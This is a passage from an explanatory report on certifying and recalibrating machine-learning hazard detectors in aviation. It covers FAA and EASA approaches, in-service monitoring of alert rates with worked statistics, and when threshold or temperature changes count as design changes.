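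The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) settles new technical questions with each applicant in documents called issue papers, and its 2024 roadmap for AI safety puts evidence for specific uses ahead of general standards. An applicant would therefore probably have to agree with the FAA on calibration evidence for each system.

### Recalibration after entry into service

For systems in service, EASA asks developers to decide in advance which data to record, which metrics to track, and which values should trigger an investigation. The data should show whether the assumptions about the ODD still hold, including whether the inputs have shifted. On aircraft, these checks could become part of scheduled maintenance that the approval requires.

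The alert rate is the easiest metric to track because it needs no labelled images. Suppose a system is designed to give one false alert per 1,000 approaches, and real hazards are too rare to affect the count. About ten alerts are then normal in 10,000 approaches. If 20 alerts trigger an investigation, a system still running at its design rate would trigger one by chance in 0.3% of 10,000-approach periods. That figure would rise to 53% if the true rate doubled and 98% if it tripled.

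This count doesn't include misses, so if scores fall and the system misses more vehicles, the number of alerts drops and the system appears to have improved. To find misses, the airline would need people to label a sample of recordings, chosen partly at random and partly from reported incidents. Average confidence in each condition can also reveal a shift in scores before anyone has labelled an image.

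Some changes justify a new check without waiting for statistics. These include a new camera or lens, a different windscreen, an update to the camera's image processing, and flights to a region with unfamiliar terrain or runway markings. Ten recorded approaches may be enough to show that a new lens has shifted every score by 0.1, but they are too few to establish a new false-alert rate.

If the check finds a problem, changing the temperature or the threshold looks like a small correction, since the network's weights stay the same. It is still very likely a design change, because the new values alter what the approved software does. Because the 2024 concept paper covers only frozen models, the system may not recalibrate itself in flight by learning from new data. (Switching between thresholds that were all part of the approval is different, since the software itself stays the same.)

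EASA sets out what developers must redo after four kinds of change:

| Change | Example | New data needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | approval for another airport | yes |
| Application | an aircraft detector that must also find drones | yes |
| Development environment | a newer version of the training software | no |
| Hardware | a different processor on board | no |

In all four cases, the developer has to retest the network's performance and robustness on the hardware that will run it. The four cases do not include a new threshold, a new temperature or a new camera. A camera with different contrast or noise changes the images, so it seems closest to a change of installation and would require new data.

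The evidence needed for a recalibration should depend on its effect. If engineers change the temperature of a single hazard score and rescale the threshold to match, every alert stays the same, and they mainly have to check other software that uses the score. If they raise the threshold to reduce false alerts at night, they also change the miss rate during the day, and they have to show the false-alert and miss rates again in every condition where that threshold applies. They can use the recordings that revealed the problem to choose the new value, but they need recordings of other approaches to test it.
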